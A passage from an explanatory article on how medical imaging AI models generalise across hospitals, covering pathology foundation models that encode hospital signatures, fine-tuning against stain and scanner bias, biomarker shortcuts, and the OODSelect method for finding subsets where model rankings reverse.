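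More slides therefore seem to help, but models with more training data also tend to be newer and larger, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the data. Results from Grisi and colleagues suggest that training on slides can even make a model less robust. They tested 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph node tiles with and without breast cancer from five Dutch centres, along with a control model trained on ordinary photographs. The control scored 0.56 on the robustness index. Twelve of the pathology models scored lower, including UNI with 0.11 and Phikon-v2 with 0.02. Those two were better than the control at distinguishing tumour from healthy tissue, but they were even better at distinguishing the centres.

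The practical danger depends on a hospital's mix of cases. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model in the PathoROB research that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy. The sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy tissue.

### Measuring every tile

A model can have a good average score even when the hospital dominates some tiles. Grisi and colleagues found that the robustness index also ignores many tiles. On Camelyon, most tiles had the same diagnosis and centre as all 11 of their nearest neighbours, so they added nothing to $SO$ or $OS$. Only 10% to 46% of tiles affected the score, depending on the model, so two models' scores could be based on different tiles.

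They therefore replaced the count with a distance. For each tile, they find the five nearest tiles with the same biology from another centre and the five nearest with different biology from the same centre, however far away these are. They then express the difference between the average distances to the two groups as a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive if the tiles with the same biology are closer.

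None of the 20 pathology models was robust for every tile:

| Model | Robustness index | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9% |
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI2-h | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |

CONCH and Virchow2 had the same median margin, but CONCH had nearly twice as many tiles with negative margins. On two other benchmarks, margins were generally higher, but the average margin for the worst tenth of tiles was still negative for every model.

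A negative margin can have causes other than hospital bias. A tile labelled as tumour that contains only a few cancer cells really does look like healthy tissue, and the most similar healthy tissue is likely to come from the same laboratory. Some of the worst tenth may be such tiles. Still, when Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a shortcut, models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, so the margin does measure something that matters for diagnosis.

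The new measure adds little if the goal is only to rank models. Its ranking correlated 0.95 with the robustness index's ranking on Camelyon, and both closely followed how easily a classifier could identify the centre from the embeddings.

A model can also be robust without being good at the task. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate biopsies from a single hospital. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, was the best at grading tiles from a slide left out of training (60% correct), but the individual slide was also easiest to identify from its embeddings (90%). The slide was harder to identify from Virchow2's embeddings (81%), but Virchow2 graded only 47% of the tiles correctly. With nine slides, the exact ranking means little, but a hospital choosing a model would want to see both its grading accuracy and how easily slides can be identified from its embeddings.

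### Fine-tuning against stains and scanners

Two groups tried to make existing foundation models more robust with a short period of extra training. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The second study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), covered seven models, five of which were also in the first. The "before" column uses the first study's figures, which differ from the second study's by at most 0.011.

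| Model | Before | After, first study | After, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

According to the second study, the first group's preprint did not describe its method as of September 2026, though the group has released two of the fine-tuned models. The second group fully describes its method, which uses a public dataset of stained tissue slices. Laboratory staff cut neighbouring slices from one block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. This produced 91 images of nearly the same tissue, divided into 16,278 matching locations.

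At each step, the algorithm takes 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner, $a$ and $b$. For every tile from $a$, the model has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 from $b$. Leaving out some weights, the error for location $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_{a,i},\,z_{b,i}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\langle z_{a,i},\,z_{b,j}\rangle/\tau)}$$

where $z_{a,i}$ is a processed version of the tile's embedding, the angle brackets measure how similar two of these are, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The error is small only if the matching tile is much more similar than the other 899. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help. The model has to rely on the tissue.

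This is more direct than using an algorithm to infer from diagnoses which features are stable. The matched images show which differences don't matter, and nobody has to label shortcuts. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) applied the same idea earlier to lung cancer specimens scanned on several machines, but left the foundation model unchanged and trained an additional network on top of it.

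The second study's final scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training. This problem doesn't affect their results on two scanners and three stains that they had excluded from training, where the models also became much better at finding the matching tile. The first group's results on Camelyon are encouraging too, since none of the dataset's five centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles clustered by centre, with the three centres that had the same type of scanner sharing one cluster. Afterwards, the embeddings clustered by diagnosis.

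Fine-tuning worked better for some models than others. Phikon's index on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Even the best models have an average index of about 0.92. The margin analysis covered 20 models but not the fine-tuned versions, so we don't know how many of their tiles the hospital still dominates.

Removing the hospital signal doesn't seem to have removed useful information about the tissue, since the models' scores on other benchmarks rose modestly. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement on these benchmarks, but this figure appears to describe the models' positions in the rankings, not their scores. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on a set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

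### Predicting one biomarker through another

Some shortcuts are in the tissue itself, so a model can use them even if it ignores stains and scanners. In a March 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick studied such shortcuts in models that predict *biomarkers*, molecular features of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. According to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*, they analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

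BRAF mutations, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability, so a model can learn to recognise the instability and predict the mutation from that. The researchers tested for this in subgroups where the other feature is the same for every patient, such as only tumours with microsatellite instability or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially within these subgroups. The test works like matching patients by scanner, but it holds a property of the tumour constant instead.

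Suppose 200 of 1,000 colorectal tumours have microsatellite instability. The BRAF mutation occurs in 100 of these 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects the instability perfectly, but no other sign of the mutation, puts 71% of the mutated tumours and 12% of the others in its high-risk group. Its AUC for the mutation is 0.80 overall, but 0.5 among the 200 tumours with instability, because it gives them all the same score.

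The model would also score 0.80 at a second hospital with similar patients, whatever stain and scanner that hospital used. Microsatellite instability, like a chest drain, looks much the same everywhere. Fine-tuning on matched slides wouldn't remove the shortcut either, because the instability is a property of the tissue, present under every stain.

The model fails when the two features no longer occur together. People with Lynch syndrome inherit a tendency to develop tumours with microsatellite instability, but these tumours rarely have the BRAF mutation. At a clinic that sees many families with the syndrome, perhaps only 10 of 200 tumours with instability have the mutation, the same 5% rate as among the other 800 tumours. The model still detects the instability perfectly, but its AUC for BRAF is 0.5. If doctors treated its high-risk group as mutated, they would be right about 5% of those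 patients instead of 50%.

Howard and colleagues found that networks could still predict BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer from TCGA slides when no hospital's slides were in both the training and test sets. They note that such predictions have also worked on external data. These tests are good evidence that the networks weren't just recognising hospitals. But a network that detected only microsatellite instability would also pass them, as long as it occurred together with BRAF mutations in the test patients.

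A model whose accuracy falls within a subgroup may still have learned something about the mutation itself. If it uses both the instability and a real sign of the mutation, its score will fall among patients with the same instability status but stay above chance. The subgroup score is therefore the better measure of what a model adds for a doctor who already knows the patient's other test results.

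The Warwick researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For certain biomarkers, the models' accuracy was just over 80%, while grade alone gave around 75%. That gain may still be worth having if the software is cheap. The researchers see a role for such models in research and in deciding which patients to test first, but they advise against using them in place of molecular tests.

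## Models that score well on average at a second hospital

When a developer compares several models, the most accurate one at the first hospital is often also the most accurate at the second. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple regressions to large neural networks, on new data similar to their training data and on data from elsewhere. For most of the photograph and satellite-image datasets, plotting each model's two accuracies against each other placed the models almost exactly on a rising line. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

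A model on the line can still lose accuracy. Miller and colleagues derive the pattern from a simple model of the data:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy at site 2})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy at site 1})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. $\alpha$ is the fraction of the original difference between the two classes, such as sick and healthy, that remains at the second site, and $\gamma$ is how noisy the data are there relative to the first site. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 88% and one with 80% falls to 72%, so their ranking stays the same.

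The proof allows one further difference at the second site if it is random and unrelated to what the models learned. In data with many features, such a difference hardly affects any model. But when models rely on a shortcut, they have learned the feature that changes. Tissue slides, whose stains vary between laboratories, were one of the exceptions in the study. Models that were 95% accurate on slides like those in training scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital.

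Chest X-ray models that score higher at the hospital that supplied their training data also seem to score higher elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on other public collections. They compared the networks within 16 combinations of a finding and a patient attribute, such as age or sex. In every combination, networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a higher AUC on the other collections.

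Some researchers infer from good average scores at a second hospital that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. They reason that if models often gained accuracy at the first hospital through shortcuts that fail at the second, the best models at the first should do badly at the second.

Yang and colleagues also measured each network's fairness gap, which is how much more often it missed a disease in one group of patients than in another. Networks kept their ranking by overall AUC outside MIMIC-CXR, but in five of the 16 combinations, those with a smaller fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a larger one elsewhere.

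### An average that hides a reversal

In the worked example, suppose again that hospital B's bedside machine prints the same text tag as A's. The tag rule is still right about 90% of patients at both hospitals and the lung rule about 80%, so the ranking carries over perfectly. B's 1,000 patients divide as follows:

| | Tag matches the diagnosis | Tag conflicts with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lung rule right | 720 | 80 |
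| Lung rule wrong | 180 | 20 |

The tag rule is more accurate overall, but it is wrong about all 100 patients in the last column, while the lung rule is right about 80 of them. The collapsed-lung model similarly did worse on patients without chest drains.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages often hide reversals like this. They mention an opposing view, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on average in the new data. By that standard the tag would be harmless, even though it has nothing to do with the disease and the 100 patients still get the wrong diagnosis.

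### How OODSelect works

In the example we know about the tag, so we know which patients to look at. Salaudeen and colleagues wanted to find such patients without any record of marks, drains or demographics. Their method, OODSelect, takes its name from "out-of-distribution", the technical term for data that differ from the training data. It works in four steps:

1. Train many different models on the first hospital's data and measure each one's accuracy on new patients there.
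2. Run all the models on the second hospital's images and record whether each model is right about each image.
3. Give every image a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted images.
4. Adjust the weights until the models that were most accurate at the first hospital are, as far as possible, the least accurate on the weighted images.

If $Z_{ij}$ is 1 when model $i$ is right about image $j$ and 0 otherwise, the accuracy of model $i$ on images with weights $s_j$ is

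$$b_i(s)=\frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The search then minimises

$$\text{corr}\big(a,\,b(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $a$ contains the models' accuracies at the first hospital and $S$ is the desired number of images. The correlation runs from −1, a perfect reversal, to 1, and the researchers calculate it after stretching both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the subset close to size $S$. By the end of the search, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so the images with high weights form the subset.

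For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 networks on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and a Vietnamese collection, VinDr-CXR, to decide whether a film showed any abnormal finding. MIMIC-CXR served as the second hospital. For tissue slides, they used the Camelyon collection and tested on two hospitals left out of training. They also tried four datasets from outside medicine. The table gives the largest subset they report for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

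| Test data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Subset | Share of cases | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 |
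| Photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 |

Random subsets of 2,500 or more chest X-rays had correlations close to that of the full set. The size of the reversed subset varies widely between datasets and is very small for sketches.

### "Worst for 75% of patients"

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article (Jarvis, 2026), reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The paper rounds the 77% in the table to 75%. The "first hospital" was four collections from different places, and the percentage is of X-rays, not patients.

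A correlation of −0.46 is also far from a complete reversal, since accuracy in the first four collections explains about a fifth of the variation in accuracy on the subset. The correlation was closer to a complete reversal, at −0.91, on a smaller subset of 45,000 films, or 63% of the total.

A few patients can cause even a strong reversal in a subset that contains most patients. Suppose the search at hospital B has to choose between the tag rule and the lung rule. It can include the 80 patients whom only the lung rule gets right, along with the 720 whom both rules get right and the 20 whom both get wrong, since those 740 don't affect which rule is ahead. It can also include 79 of the 180 whom only the tag rule gets right. Of the 899 patients in this subset, the lung rule is right about 800 and the tag rule about 799.

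The tag rule is now the worse model for almost 90% of B's patients, although only 80 would get a better diagnosis from the lung rule. The X-ray result can be read in a similar way. The better models get their higher average on MIMIC-CXR from about a quarter of the films, and they tend to do worse on the remaining films taken together. We can't tell from the correlation whether they do slightly or much worse, because it measures the order of the models and how regular the pattern is, not how many diagnoses change.

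A hospital might not choose the model with the highest average score if it knew that the model's gains came from easy cases and its losses from urgent ones.

### Could the search have found reversals by chance?

When two models disagree, each will be right about some patients the other gets wrong, so someone who picks patients after seeing the results can make either model look worse. A search that can adjust 71,433 weights could probably reverse the ranking of a fixed set of networks even if their errors were random.

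Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by holding out networks. They used 60% of the networks to choose the images, 20% to choose the settings of the search and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations, shown in the table. Random errors would not repeat in new networks, so a reversal that persists reflects something the networks have in common. In a stricter test on the X-rays, the two sets of networks also had different designs. The strength of the correlation changed, but the researchers say their conclusions did not.

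To check whether a few unusual networks were responsible for the reversals, they also correlated the models' ranks instead of their accuracies. On the 55,000 X-rays, the rank correlation was still negative, at −0.32. On the subset from tissue hospital 5 where the ordinary correlation was −0.62, the rank correlation was 0.28. A minority of networks with extreme scores probably produced the reversal there, so the 41% in the table is much weaker evidence than the X-ray result.

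The researchers chose the X-rays using one set of networks and tested other networks on the same X-rays, without holding out any patients. The result shows that these X-rays are a problem for this kind of network, but not that a doctor could recognise the next such patient. To show that, the researchers would have to describe the subset using half of the X-rays and find the same reversal among those in the other half that fit the description.

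The researchers did look for clinical features that distinguished the selected subset. In the subset, 39% of films had no finding, against 38% in the full set, so the subset wasn't simply made up of sicker or healthier patients. The share labelled with less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was higher in the subset, at 68% against 61%. (These figures are surprisingly high, and may count only films whose reports mention such a condition.) Sex, race and the presence of support devices, such as tubes, also differed significantly.

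With tens of thousands of films, small differences easily reach statistical significance, and a shift from 61% to 68% doesn't define a type of patient. The paper concludes that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest. A more direct test would compare the models on all such patients, without any search. For the tissue slides, the researchers had too little information about the patients to try to describe them.

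A stable reversal may also arise without a shortcut. If we replace the tag in the worked example with a second real sign of the disease that is correct for 90% of patients, all the numbers stay the same. The better model still fails on the 100 patients in whom that sign is misleading, and OODSelect would find them just as easily.

Wrong labels could also explain the reversal, because a more accurate model disagrees with them more often. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this because the correlation was usually near zero in the cases that models most often got wrong. For X-rays, though, it was −0.44 on the 7,500 most misclassified films, so wrong labels may account for some of the reversal there.

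General-purpose models that link images and text, with no special training on the first hospitals' X-rays, showed no reversal on the selected X-rays (correlation 0.94). This fits the shortcut explanation better than wrong labels, because if most of the selected X-rays were mislabeled, better models of this kind should have done worse on them too. The researchers warn against concluding that these models are robust, since the models may have seen the public X-rays during training.

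In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues say that the positive correlation between hospitals is often an artefact of averaging. In the abstract of the conference version, they say only that it *can* be one, which is closer to what the experiments support.

### What a second hospital's score is for

A good average score at a second hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned only the disease. Researchers disagree about whether learning only the disease should be the goal. Salaudeen told Jarvis that he wants models to look at a patient's anatomy and then decide. On this view, a model should work everywhere, and a poor score at a second hospital means it has learned the wrong thing.

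The strongest argument for this position is that the model can also fail at the first hospital. If A replaces its bedside machine with one that prints no tag, a model that relies on the tag will stop detecting sick patients there. A test at another hospital could have revealed the problem earlier. Small hospitals also need models from elsewhere. The Indiana network in the pneumonia study had 39 positive X-rays, far too few to train its own model and barely enough to check one.

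Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues for local models in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He agrees that a model based purely on biology should work everywhere, but readmission also depends on how a hospital plans discharges and follow-up. Shah would suspect a problem with a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. A model forced to behave the same at every site may be mediocre at all of them. He would rather have hospitals share recipes for training and evaluating models, so that each can build its own.

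Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to features that plausibly cause the outcome. In all 16 prediction tasks, which used tables of data on health, employment and other subjects, the models with all the features were more accurate, both on familiar data and in new settings. This seriously challenges the idea that removing non-causal features helps models work in new settings. But the scores are averages, which can hide the kind of reversal OODSelect looks for, and a column in a table is rarely as arbitrary as a text tag on an X-ray.

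It seems right for a diagnostic model to read images the same way in every hospital, because a patch of pneumonia should count as evidence of pneumonia in any of them. But the prevalence of pneumonia varies between hospitals, so each should supply its own prevalence figure and cut-off.

Cut-offs need local checks. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a chest X-ray model whose specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, ranged from 57% to 100% across five datasets at the same cut-off. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models still detected over 85% of sick patients in most external tests, but specificity fell by up to 24%. It recommends external validation and local testing.

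Local models are better suited to predicting readmissions, missed appointments and demand for beds, because the hospital's own practices are part of what the model has to predict. For these, a model's score at a second hospital matters mainly to that hospital. Shah's recipe, a learning algorithm in the sense used here, should carry over, but like the text-cropping algorithm, it needs a fresh test at each hospital that uses it.

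Shah also says that models predicting sepsis or death needn't work everywhere. Like the Epic model, a locally trained sepsis model could get much of its score from predictions made after doctors had begun to act, so the hospital would have to leave those predictions out when it tested its model. It would also have to repeat the test whenever doctors changed how they order cultures or antibiotics.
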